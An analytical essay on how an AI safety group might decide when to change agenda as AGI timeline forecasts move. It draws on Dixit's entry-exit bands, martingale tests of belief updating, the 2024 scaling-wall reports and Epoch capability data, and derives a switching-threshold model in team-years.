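Mean reversion, the opposite of a lasting shock, is the tendency of a price to return to a normal level. Dixit argued that it widens the band. A firm thinking of entering when the price is unusually high expects it to fall, so the firm waits for an even higher one. A firm already in the market will tolerate a larger loss when the price is unusually low, because it expects a recovery.

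Mean reversion also has a second, opposing effect. Tsekrekos (2013), in *Irreversible exit decisions under mean-reverting uncertainty*, calls it the variance effect and credits it to earlier work by Sarkar. Because the price keeps returning to its normal level, long-run uncertainty is lower and the investment trigger is closer. Tvedt (2022), in *Optimal Entry and Exit Decisions Under Uncertainty*, likewise separates the effect on variance from the effect on expected income. The effect on income also depends on the normal price level. If that level is well above full cost, the firm has good reason to enter early, even if today's price is low.

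Bertolosi and colleagues' comparison helps to separate the two effects. They start with a mean-reverting price and choose the random walk that best matches its average and spread over periods of up to 30 years. In the most volatile scenario, the mean-reverting price has a volatility of 30 per cent and the matching random walk about 17 per cent. The firm's band runs from 1.36 to 2.16 with the mean-reverting price and from 1.46 to 2.00 with the random walk, so it is a third narrower with the random walk. Since the long-run spread is about the same in both cases, most of the difference probably comes from the expected return to normal, as Dixit's argument implies. But a random walk with 30 per cent volatility would have a wider band than the matched one, so a comparison at equal volatility could turn out differently.

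Whether the firm can reverse its investment also matters. In *Hysteresis Effects under CIR Interest Rates*, Dias and Shackleton (2010) consider a firm that invests when interest rates fall far enough and sells when they rise. They find that the range of inaction tends to be wider when interest rates revert to a mean, but that if the firm can never sell, mean reversion makes it invest sooner. In their example, the firm invests once the rate falls to 7.23 per cent, whereas without mean reversion it would wait for 1.94 per cent.

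In *The effect of mean reversion on entry and exit decisions under uncertainty*, Tsekrekos (2010) reworked Dixit's model with a mean-reverting price and found significant changes in both entry and exit. Tsekrekos warns against approximating the price with a simpler random walk when studying investment across an industry. Bertolosi and colleagues, however, find that a well-calibrated simple model does little harm when volatility and mean reversion are both moderate, though they advise against it when mean reversion is strong.

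A safety group whose estimate of the new programme's value has just jumped should therefore ask how long the jump is likely to last. If it comes from excitement about a product launch, and such excitement has usually faded within months, the group has reason to wait for a higher estimate before it pivots. A narrower band between the two thresholds makes sense if the cause is a new training method that other laboratories have already reproduced, because the estimate is then less likely to fall back.

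## How much AGI timeline forecasts move, and how much of that is information

To judge whether a jump in its AGI timeline estimate will last, a safety group can start with how earlier jumps turned out. Some forecasters have moved their published dates by years within months, in both directions. Part of that movement reflects what people learned about AI, and the rest comes from corrected models, changed definitions, new participants and mood.

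### The forecasts since 2020

The longest public series of AGI forecasts come from two questions on Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who wants to take part. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* sets the easier milestone. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets four conditions, including broad robotic skill, but does not require long independent projects or original scientific ideas.

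In mid-2023 the technology news site The Decoder reported that the median forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. The median is the date by which forecasters see a 50 per cent chance of arrival. For general AI, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin 2026) gives the median as of January 2026, and Longterm Wiki records the median from late February. The dates of the 2024 and early 2025 readings are approximate.

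| When | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | – |
| July 2022 | – | June 2036 |
| September 2022 | – | July 2043 |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | – |
| Around December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
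| Autumn 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The other closely watched series comes from the small research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which companies automate AI research in 2027. Even then, two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought events would probably take longer, and their medians were 2028 and the early 2030s. By the end of 2025 they were forecasting when an AGI company would have an "automated coder", meaning that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. With a new forecasting model that December, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put their medians at mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their timelines shortened slightly again later in the year.

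Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to late 2029 and back to 2028 in about a year. The forecasts use slightly different milestones, but an organisation that changed its plans each time would have made a change and then reversed it.

Other forecasters followed a similar course. In April 2026 one of them charted how AGI timelines had changed among people who had given at least two dated forecasts. Most shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 most lengthened them, including Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and only the writer Benjamin Todd shortened his. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 shortened their timelines. The chart is rough because its maker rounded the forecasts to four dates, guessed some of the uncertainty ranges and accepted definitions of AGI that were only broadly similar.

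Forecast series sometimes move in opposite directions. Between late 2024 and autumn 2026, Metaculus's median date for general AI became about 14 months earlier, while its median for weakly general AI became about nine months later. Two groups that each followed a different one of these questions would have drawn opposite conclusions about whether timelines were shortening. Both changes could still be reasonable. The weaker milestone was due soon and had not arrived, so forecasters had to move its date back, while for the harder milestone they were putting less probability on very late dates.

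The forecasts also moved at different times. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their medians forward by about a year and a half. Metaculus's median for general AI moved only nine months between January and June, then more than two years by the end of autumn.

### What made the dates move

Some forecast revisions responded to new evidence. Wiblin traces the longer timelines of 2025 partly to disappointment with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They had become much better at mathematics and coding, but those gains didn't carry over to messier tasks such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of their improvement also seemed to come from longer thinking time, which companies could not afford to keep extending. But *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), recorded five months later, lists as new evidence the finding that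 extra thinking time had mattered less than people believed, which weakens the second reason for longer timelines.

The revision of early 2026 reflected both new data and a change in judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely heavily on tests by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. They added results for three new models, switched to a newer version of the tests and concluded that this length was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also changed his estimate of what an automated coder would need to achieve, from an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on tasks that take one year, because the latest model had impressed him.

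By a rough calculation, the lower bar accounts for perhaps a third of Kokotajlo's revision. On a steady exponential trend, growing from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. The share would be smaller if progress sped up, as the group's model allows.

Other changes happened without any news. As AI improves, further improvements become harder to find, and Wiblin reports that the first *AI 2027* model left this out. Adding it lengthened the timelines by one to two years. This revision corrected a mistake in the original reasoning, which is a good reason to change a forecast, and it is unlikely to be reversed.

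Changes of definition are easier to misread. One reader of the December 2025 model took 2027, the year in the scenario, as the earlier forecast and described a four-year delay to 2031. In the same discussion, the AI Futures Project repeated that the authors' own medians had been later than 2027. In 2026 the group decided that its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. That assumption can make a forecast date earlier even if nobody has changed their mind about the technology.

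The median forecast can also move because the group of forecasters changes. About 1,440 people had answered Metaculus's general AI question around December 2024, and about 1,800 had by February 2026. Roughly a fifth of the later group were therefore newcomers, who could have shifted the median even if nobody else revised their forecast. Newcomers can't explain the changes in the April 2026 chart, which follows the same individuals throughout.

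The remaining explanation for the movement in forecasts is mood. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later he described them as an earthquake in his profession. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests of AI ability, had been rising at much the same rate since September 2024. Wiblin concludes that sentiment about AI has swung somewhat independently of the technical facts. Karpathy may have learned something real, because an agent can become useful quite suddenly once it makes few enough errors, even if average test scores rise smoothly. But the index gives little support for his earlier pessimism.

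### Why a rational belief cannot drift predictably

Someone who knows that they will be more confident next month should be more confident now. Suppose a group gives a 50 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2032, and is waiting for the results of a large experiment. It sees a 40 per cent chance of a good result, which would raise its estimate to 80 per cent. Otherwise its estimate will fall to 30 per cent. The average of the future estimates is

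0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5,

which is the estimate it holds today. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If the average came to 0.6, the group would already have reason to believe 60 per cent.

The property allows large movements as long as their direction is unpredictable. A forecaster can reasonably expect Metaculus's median to be five years earlier than today's at some point in the next three years, and five years later than today's at another point. From 2022 on, the median forecast for general AI moved by more than five years in each direction, from June 2036 to July 2043 and then back to March 2038.

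A forecast date also doesn't have to move later as often as it moves earlier. Suppose every year has a 10 per cent chance of bringing AGI, so the expected wait is always ten years. Each year, there is a 90 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive and the expected date moves one year later, and a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives nine years ahead of the expected date. These changes cancel on average (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9), but an observer would mostly see the date move later.

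The martingale property also requires a fixed event, such as "AGI by the end of 2032". The deadline in "AGI within five years" moves every day, so a rational person's probability for it can change predictably. Someone certain that AGI would arrive at the end of 2035 would put the five-year probability at zero today and at 100 per cent from the end of 2030. A group may still want the five-year figure for its decisions, but it needs a fixed deadline to check whether its beliefs are moving too much.

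### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the martingale property into a test of rational updating that doesn't require knowing the evidence behind a forecast. The test compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and falls to zero at 0 and 100 per cent. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so a forecaster who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting more certain.

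The proof takes one line. If a belief moves from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

A rational forecaster's q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. In the experiment example, expected movement is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 and falls to an average of 0.19, which is also a drop of 0.06.

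The right-hand side is positive whenever a belief moves back towards 50 per cent. Excess movement, the amount by which movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty, therefore measures how strongly a forecaster tends to retreat to the middle. Suppose a group's probability of AGI by a fixed date goes from 0.30 to 0.60, then to 0.35 and then to 0.55. Its movement is

0.30² + 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.0900 + 0.0625 + 0.0400 = 0.1925.

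After three revisions, the group's uncertainty has risen from 0.21 to 0.2475, an increase of 0.0375. The excess is therefore 0.1925 + 0.0375 = 0.23.

One such path proves very little, even though it looks bad. A rational forecaster who starts at 30 per cent and eventually learns the answer will have total movement of 0.21 on average, which is more than this group has accumulated so far. The better of Augenblick and Rabin's two general formulas would let an observer reject rational updating with 95 per cent confidence only if movement exceeded about 2.5, which would take 28 swings of 30 points each. Augenblick and Rabin think the true cut-off is much lower, perhaps half as high, but three swings would still fall far short of it.

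In practice, the test pools many forecasts, and a rule of thumb is that their total movement should be at least 3. Sixteen independent paths like the one above would be enough, but timeline forecasts are not independent, because forecasters read the same announcements and often each other's work.

Results are mixed in areas with plenty of data. Augenblick and Rabin examined predictions by more than three thousand people about nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20 per cent more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement was close to the fall in uncertainty after they removed very rapid price changes. This is some reason to trust a deep market more than one person whose forecasts swing widely, though no comparable market has a record of resolved AGI questions.

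Another problem is that most published AGI series forecast dates. A large swing in a probability is easy to recognise because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but dates have no such scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however wild, could be likely under some pattern of evidence. To judge whether a forecast date has moved too much, an observer also needs its variance, a measure of how widely the forecaster spreads the possible dates.

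Metaculus's quartiles, the dates that enclose the middle half of the probability, allow a crude comparison between how much the forecast for general AI moved and how much its uncertainty changed. If we treat each forecast as a bell curve, its variance fell by 96 square years, from about 136 around December 2024 to about 40 in autumn 2026. The squared movements of the median between the readings in the table add up to only about 21, so the forecast looks sluggish over that period. But from early 2025 to June 2026 the squared movements add up to 13 while the variance rose by about 9, so over those dates the same forecast looks jumpy. The real distributions are also lopsided, and the calculation misses any movement between readings. It neither supports nor rules out the common impression that timelines have obviously swung too much.

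Kokotajlo and Lifland accept the principle behind the test. When a reader asked whether their uncertainty should shrink over the coming year, they answered that it should in expectation, "or else we're messing something up". They added that their uncertainty could easily grow, particularly if timelines lengthened, because forecasts of later dates are spread over more years.

### Weak signals and strong ones

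How people respond to news depends on how reliable it is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023) showed 500 people signals about which of two equally likely states was true. The signals came in 16 strengths, from barely better than a coin toss to highly reliable. Participants over-reacted when a signal was right less than 60 per cent of the time and under-reacted when it was right at least two-thirds of the time. The switch came at about 64 per cent.

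The fitted curve implies that people treat a signal that is right 51 per cent of the time as if it were twice as strong, or right 52 per cent of the time. They treat a signal that is right 90 per cent of the time as if it were right about 83 per cent of the time. When participants could buy signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

Markets follow a similar pattern. Augenblick and colleagues analyzed over 5 million sports betting transactions and over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified long before the outcome, when a day's news contains little information, but tended to move too little shortly before it.

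Most AI news is weak evidence about a date several years away. A disappointing product launch or one researcher's change of mind on a podcast might justify a shift of a point or two, but these findings suggest that people will often shift by more. Strong evidence is rarer and may get too small a response. The slow reaction on Metaculus in the first half of 2026, followed by a large one, would fit this pattern, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that unpaid volunteers took months to return and update their answers.

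*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, a later paper, finds that the pattern can break down when people overlook several features of the evidence at once. How a group frames its question may also matter. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), experiment participants under-reacted to information when inferring an underlying state but over-reacted to the same information when revising a forecast of a future outcome. A group that asks "when will AGI arrive?" could therefore revise its views more than one that asks "is the current method of building AI enough?", even if both read the same papers.

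### Volatility and noise

In Dixit's model, volatility widens the band because the value of the new work really changes. But if a group's considered view stays at 50 per cent and its monthly answers vary between 45 and 55 only because of noise, there is no news to wait for, and the variation gives the group no reason to demand stronger evidence before a pivot.

Noise can still make up most of a naive measure of volatility. Augenblick and Rabin show that random error with variance s² adds 2s² of squared movement to every revision. Suppose real news moves a belief by about 16 points in a typical year (0.025 of squared movement), and each monthly estimate has a random error of about 5 points. The errors add 0.005 a month, or 0.06 a year. A group that summed its squared monthly changes would get 0.085 and conclude that its belief moves by 29 points a year, nearly twice the true figure. If it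 instead compared estimates a year apart, it would get 0.03, or about 17 points.

An error of that size matters because the band widens with volatility. In the central case of Dixit's model, doubling volatility from 10 to 20 per cent widened the band by about 60 per cent. A group that mistook noise for news would therefore wait too long. It could also make the opposite mistake and pivot on a random error of a few points, if it calculated a sensible narrow band but compared it with raw monthly figures. It should filter out the noise first, then use the filtered estimate both to measure volatility and to judge when a threshold has been crossed.

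Averaging several people's estimates removes their individual errors but not the effect of a shared mood, and over-reaction to weak news is likely to be shared. A change of definition can also move an estimate without any change in belief, so the group should restate its old estimate under the new definition before comparing it with the new estimate.

The mathematics also limits how volatile a rational belief can be. For a belief at 50 per cent, expected future movement can't exceed 0.25, however much news is coming, because there is only 0.25 of uncertainty to remove. If the answer will be known in ten years and the news arrives evenly, that allows 0.025 a year. The square root of 0.025 is about 0.16, which gives the 16 points in the example.

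| Current probability | Expected movement left | Typical yearly change if the answer comes in 5 years | Typical yearly change if it comes in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 22 points | 16 points |
| 30% | 0.21 | 20 points | 14 points |
| 10% | 0.09 | 13 points | 9 points |

A belief can move faster than this for a while, but then it has less movement left for later. A forecast that started at 50 per cent and moved 30 points a year would use up its whole 0.25 in less than three years. A group whose estimate has swung that much may have lived through an unusually informative period or may have been reacting to noise. In either case, it should not put the figure straight into a model with constant volatility, because that would mean assuming the same volatility will continue for the next decade.

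## The 2024–2025 "scaling wall" reports and what followed

In November 2024, three news organisations reported within five days of one another that leading AI companies were getting less than they had hoped from their largest models. Some commentators concluded that progress had hit a wall. Less than ten weeks later, two new models had made that conclusion look premature. A safety organisation that changed its plans after the news reports and changed them back after the new models would have incurred switching costs twice.

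### A second way to improve models

Until 2024, companies improved language models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the phase in which a model learns patterns from vast amounts of text. More computing power, more data and larger models had improved results so regularly that people in the industry spoke of "scaling laws".

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that relied on reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how the company used this method, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach the model to reason at length before answering. On a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, solved 12 per cent. The results improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think.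 OpenAI noted that the limits on scaling up this method were quite different from those on pre-training.

People who compared answers from GPT-4o and an early version of o1 strongly preferred o1 on reasoning tasks but not on some ordinary language tasks. Still, by the time of the November news, there was already public evidence that the companies could improve their models by means other than larger pre-training runs.

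### What the reports said

The first report, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* (2024), said that the basic models behind ChatGPT seemed to be improving more slowly and that OpenAI was developing new techniques to compensate. According to TechCrunch's 9 November summary, *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), employees who tested OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, found that it improved on the company's existing models, but by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and it might not be reliably better at coding.

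Reuters followed on 11 November with *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024). In it, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, said that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. His view carried weight because he had been an early advocate of scaling, though his new company was working on an alternative and stood to gain from the claim. Three unnamed sources described delays and disappointing results at major laboratories. Hu and Tong also listed practical causes, including hardware failures, power shortages and a lack of fresh data. But much of their article was about the method behind o1, which a dozen researchers and investors thought could reshape competition in AI.

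Bloomberg's story came out on 13 November, and NDTV republished it as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. It had the most detail about individual models:

- Two people said Orion had missed OpenAI's performance target. In late summer it had done poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training.
- Three people said Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's expectations.
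- Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous version, but one person said the improvement was too small for a model of its size and cost.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Bloomberg that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said on a podcast that week that he would bet on the scaling laws continuing to hold but wasn't certain.

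Commentators drew different conclusions from the same stories. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* began by saying that language models seemed to have hit a ceiling. In *The AI Wall*, Siegler thought a temporary plateau was more likely. Marketing AI Institute reproduced a post, apparently by an OpenAI employee, arguing that companies could now scale both training and thinking time.

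The reports were probably accurate about the models they described, because several people at different companies told similar stories and the companies didn't deny them. But two of the three reports relied on accounts of the same model, Orion, so a reader who treated them as three independent pieces of evidence would have overreacted.

### The new models of December and January

Bloomberg Businessweek's *AI Giants Seek New Tactics Now That ‘Low-Hanging Fruit’ Is Gone* (2024) appeared on 19 December. The next day OpenAI presented results for o3, the successor to o1, on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The best score by a GPT model had taken four years to rise from 0 to 5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the competition's spending limit and 87.5 per cent with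 about 172 times as much computing power.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75 per cent of the test's public training puzzles. On later price estimates, the model cost about $26 a puzzle at the lower setting and $4,560 at the higher one, while a person could solve one for about $5. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 was also different from the one tested. ARC Prize did not consider o3 to be AGI. It agreed with part of the November reports, holding that training ever larger versions of the older models could not have produced this result.

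DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 and published much of its method. R1 shows fairly directly how much the new training could add, because DeepSeek built it on V3, a conventional model it had released less than four weeks earlier. The research organisation Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7 on its Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.6-point difference is slightly more than conventional models gained in a typical year.

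### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the measured trend

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 followed in August. Many users were disappointed with both. The index helps explain why by showing how each model compared with those already available.

| Model | Release | Type | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Conventional | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Conventional | 128.8 |
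| o1-mini | September 2024 | Reasoning | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Reasoning | 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Conventional | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Reasoning | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Reasoning | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Reasoning | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Reasoning | 162.5 |

GPT-4.5 scored almost 9 points more than GPT-4o, but 5 points less than o1, which was ten weeks older. GPT-5 beat the best earlier model, o3-pro, by only 2.5 points, but it beat GPT-4 by nearly 24 and fell almost exactly on the trend line Epoch AI later drew through the leading reasoning models.

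Time horizons, METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete, show a similar pattern. Epoch AI calculates that the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second interval was shorter, and the horizon doubled roughly every six months in both.

More frequent releases probably made each step look smaller. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. Someone who compared GPT-5 with the model they had used in June could easily miss how far AI had come since 2023.

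Many forecasters shortened their timelines again in early 2026, but the index had not slumped beforehand. Its top score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026.

### What the reports got right and what did not follow

The November reports were right that pre-training alone was giving disappointing returns. Epoch AI estimates that the best conventional models gained only about 6 points a year on its capabilities index from March 2023 to February 2025, less than half the later rate for reasoning models. It is less clear that conventional progress had slowed. Bloomberg's sources said Orion was a smaller step than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. But in an Epoch dataset that goes back to 2021, GPT-4 scored about 7 points higher than GPT-3.5, and Orion, released as GPT-4.5, scored 7 to 9 points higher than GPT-4o, depending on the version of GPT-4o. The scores for the older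 models are very uncertain, and OpenAI kept working on Orion after the reports. The index also doesn't account for cost, which was a large part of the companies' complaint.

AI as a whole did not plateau after the reports. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two straight lines to the best scores over time and finds that progress rose from about 8 to 15 points a year around 8 April 2024, seven months before the reports. The 90 per cent interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The method also requires the two lines to meet, so it may have dated the change too early if scores actually jumped when reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

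Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allows for such a jump and finds one, along with a trend two to three times as fast for reasoning models. Three of its four measures show an acceleration. The fourth, based on unusual programming tasks with few attempts and no outside tools, shows none, but it has little data from before reasoning models. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so other kinds of work may have improved less.

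The index scale can also be criticized. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares it to IQ, where a gain of 15 points does not mean the same thing at every level. Reasoning models gained points more than twice as fast, but their usefulness may not have grown at the same rate. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that progress continued, because the newer models did better on the underlying tests whatever the scale.

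Nobody had these analyses in November 2024. A careful planner could still have noticed that the reports were about one method of improving AI and that OpenAI had published strong results from another. The reports were weak evidence about when powerful AI would arrive, but better evidence about how companies would build it. For example, if capability depended more on thinking time, a group that wanted governments to regulate models by the computing power used in training had a reason to revisit its proposals, even if its timelines hadn't changed.

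### Two arguments about changing plans

An essay posted online in January 2025 urged people in AI safety to reconsider what they were doing. It argued that a combination of developments had made many existing plans for AI governance obsolete: shorter timelines, the new Trump administration, o1, DeepSeek, huge spending on data centres, the growing use of unreleased models inside AI companies, and the absence of catastrophic risk from mainstream debate. The essay recommended more public communication, jobs inside leading laboratories and contacts with the new administration, and advised people to discount plans that would take several years.

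This case was strongest where it relied on changes that had already happened rather than on forecasts. A presidential term lasts four years, and DeepSeek could not take back a published method, so a group whose plans depended on a sympathetic government or a long American lead had little to gain by waiting for those changes to reverse. The evidence on timelines was weaker. The author relied partly on the changing views of acquaintances, acknowledged the danger of groupthink and noted that prediction sites had not moved dramatically in the preceding months.

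The author also argued that even a 30 per cent chance of powerful AI within four years could justify making short timelines a top priority, because those scenarios come first and preparing for them often takes little away from preparing for longer ones. That is plausible for a large field with many organisations, but a small team that moves all its researchers to urgent work gives up its slower projects. One commenter disputed the advice on laboratory jobs, and thought that researchers outside the companies were mostly better placed to do research because openly available models had come closer to the best ones.

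In April 2025 the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced models, argued that people in AI safety were paying far too much attention to timelines. The risk had been high enough to act on for at least two years, and a good plan should work across many possible arrival dates for AI. A plan that changed with every new forecast was probably too fragile. The PauseAI US leader had seen people drop projects that would peak around 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were often worse. These people seemed to assume that work unfinished by the median forecast date would count for nothing, though a project can have effects before it is finished and AI may well arrive after that date.

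This is a good argument against reacting to small changes, but a weaker one for ignoring timelines, because not every useful project can be made robust. A group deciding whether to train school students or test next year's models has to assume something about dates. One commenter also pointed out that forecasts had helped to persuade governments and others outside the field to take the risk seriously.

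Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, took a position between the two. He thought timelines had shortened so much between 2022 and 2024 that many people should check whether their plans still made sense. General movement-building, for instance, looked less attractive compared with direct work on AI than it had before. But he agreed that nobody should adjust their plans from month to month. He also thought many people should keep investing in skills and organisations that would pay off in the 2030s, because this might give them ten times as much influence, enough to make up for the chance of being too late.

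The arguments can be reconciled, because a large change that builds up over two years can justify a pivot even if hardly any single month's news does.

### What a single threshold would have cost

Suppose two groups each choose between an early and a late programme, using the thresholds from the example in the first section. The first group runs the early programme whenever its five-year probability is above 45 per cent. The second adopts the early programme once its probability reaches 60 per cent and keeps it until the probability falls below 30. Both start with the late programme. The estimates below are invented to follow the news.

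| Date | News | Estimate | Group with one threshold | Group with a band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | – | 42% | Late | Late |
| September 2024 | o1 | 48% | Switches to early | Late |
| November 2024 | Plateau reports | 41% | Switches to late | Late |
| January 2025 | o3 and R1 | 54% | Switches to early | Late |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 43% | Switches to late | Late |
| February 2026 | Shorter forecasts | 55% | Switches to early | Late |

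The first group pivots five times in 17 months. If each pivot loses the group 0.4 years (4.8 months) of output, the total loss is 24 months, more than the group could have produced in the whole period. The total might be somewhat lower, because the group would abandon the September and November 2024 pivots about two months after starting each. Even a group that was already running the early programme in November and changed course only then and in January would have lost up to 9.6 months.

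Staying put can also lose output. Suppose the early programme is worth 10 per cent more than the late one whenever the estimate is above 45 per cent. On that assumption, the second group ran the less valuable programme for about eight and a half months before February 2026 and lost less than one month of output. If the early programme were worth 50 per cent more, the loss would be over four months, close to the output lost in a single pivot. A group in that position might have done best to switch once, after o1, and then ignore the plateau reports. The first group made the same switch but lost the benefit by reversing it.

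There seems to be no documented case of an AI safety organisation changing its agenda, staff or public message because of the plateau reports. Some may have done so quietly, since organisations rarely announce which news reports influenced them. The clearest recorded changes were at the AI companies. OpenAI set up a team to find ways of improving its models as new training data ran short, according to TechCrunch. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder predicts a new AI age of discovery* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early November that the company would focus on o1 and its successors.

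## How wide the band should be for a safety organisation

Dixit's thresholds apply to a price that can rise without limit, whereas a safety group usually follows a probability. In finance, *Trend Following Trading Under a Regime Switching Model* (Dai, Zhang and Zhu, 2010) puts a band on a probability. It considers an investor who cannot directly observe whether the stock market is in a rising or a falling phase, and so estimates the probability of a rising phase from share prices. Two threshold curves for that probability determine when to buy and when to sell.

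A similar calculation gives a rough width for a safety organisation's band. The model below is an illustration with invented inputs, not a published result.

### A model in team-years

Suppose a group can run either a programme designed for short timelines or one designed for long timelines. Let one team-year be what the whole team produces in a year on the programme that turns out to suit the world. On the wrong programme, the team produces half as much. If p is the probability of short timelines, the short-timeline programme has an expected yearly output of p + 0.5(1 − p), and the other has 0.5p + (1 − p). The difference is

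p − 0.5.

At 50 per cent the two programmes are equally good. At 70 per cent, for example, the short-timeline programme is better by 0.2 team-years a year, or about ten weeks of work.

The model has four other inputs:

- k is the cost of switching to the short-timeline programme, in team-years.
- l is the cost of switching back.
- σ is the volatility of p. A σ of 0.1 means that the estimate typically moves by 10 percentage points in a year.
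- ρ is the discount rate plus the hazard, which is the yearly chance that the period in which the work can matter ends.

If ρ is the discount rate plus the hazard, an advantage of 1 team-year per year is worth 1/ρ team-years in total. With a discount rate of 2 per cent and a hazard of 3 per cent, ρ is 0.05 and the advantage is worth 20 team-years. If the hazard is 48 per cent instead, ρ is 0.5 and the advantage is worth 2 team-years.

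### Solving for the thresholds

Let D be the extra value of already running the short-timeline programme instead of the other one. If p moves at random with no drift, as a rational belief should, then inside the band

ρD = p − 0.5 + ½σ²D″.

This has the same form as Dixit's equation for an active firm, with this year's advantage, p − 0.5, in place of the firm's yearly profit.

Let H be the probability at which the group starts the short-timeline programme and L the probability at which it stops. Value matching requires D to equal k at H and −l at L, and smooth pasting requires its slope to be zero at both points. If m is the band's midpoint and h is half its width, the solution is

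D = (p − 0.5)/ρ − sinh(θ(p − m)) / (ρθ cosh(θh)),

where θ = √(2ρ)/σ. The functions sinh and cosh are combinations of exponentials, and their ratio, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1.

At p = m + h and p = m − h, value matching gives

(m + h − 0.5)/ρ − tanh(θh)/(ρθ) = k

(m − h − 0.5)/ρ + tanh(θh)/(ρθ) = −l.

Adding these equations gives the midpoint:

m = 0.5 + ρ(k − l)/2.

Subtracting the second from the first gives an equation for the half-width:

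h − tanh(θh)/θ = ρ(k + l)/2.

The group should start the short-timeline programme when p reaches m + h and stop when it falls to m − h. Only the total of the two costs affects the band's width, and the difference between them moves the whole band up or down.

Suppose an agenda pivot in either direction loses 0.25 team-years, or three months of output. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, θ is 3.16 and the right-hand side is 0.0125. Trial and error gives h = 0.1605, since tanh(θh)/θ is then 0.1480, which is 0.0125 less than h. The loss is the same in both directions, so the midpoint is 50 per cent and the band runs from about 34 to 66 per cent.

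### The cube-root rule

When ρ is small, tanh(θh) is close to θh − (θh)³/3. Putting this into the equation for the half-width makes ρ cancel, which leaves

h = (3σ²(k + l)/4)^(1/3).

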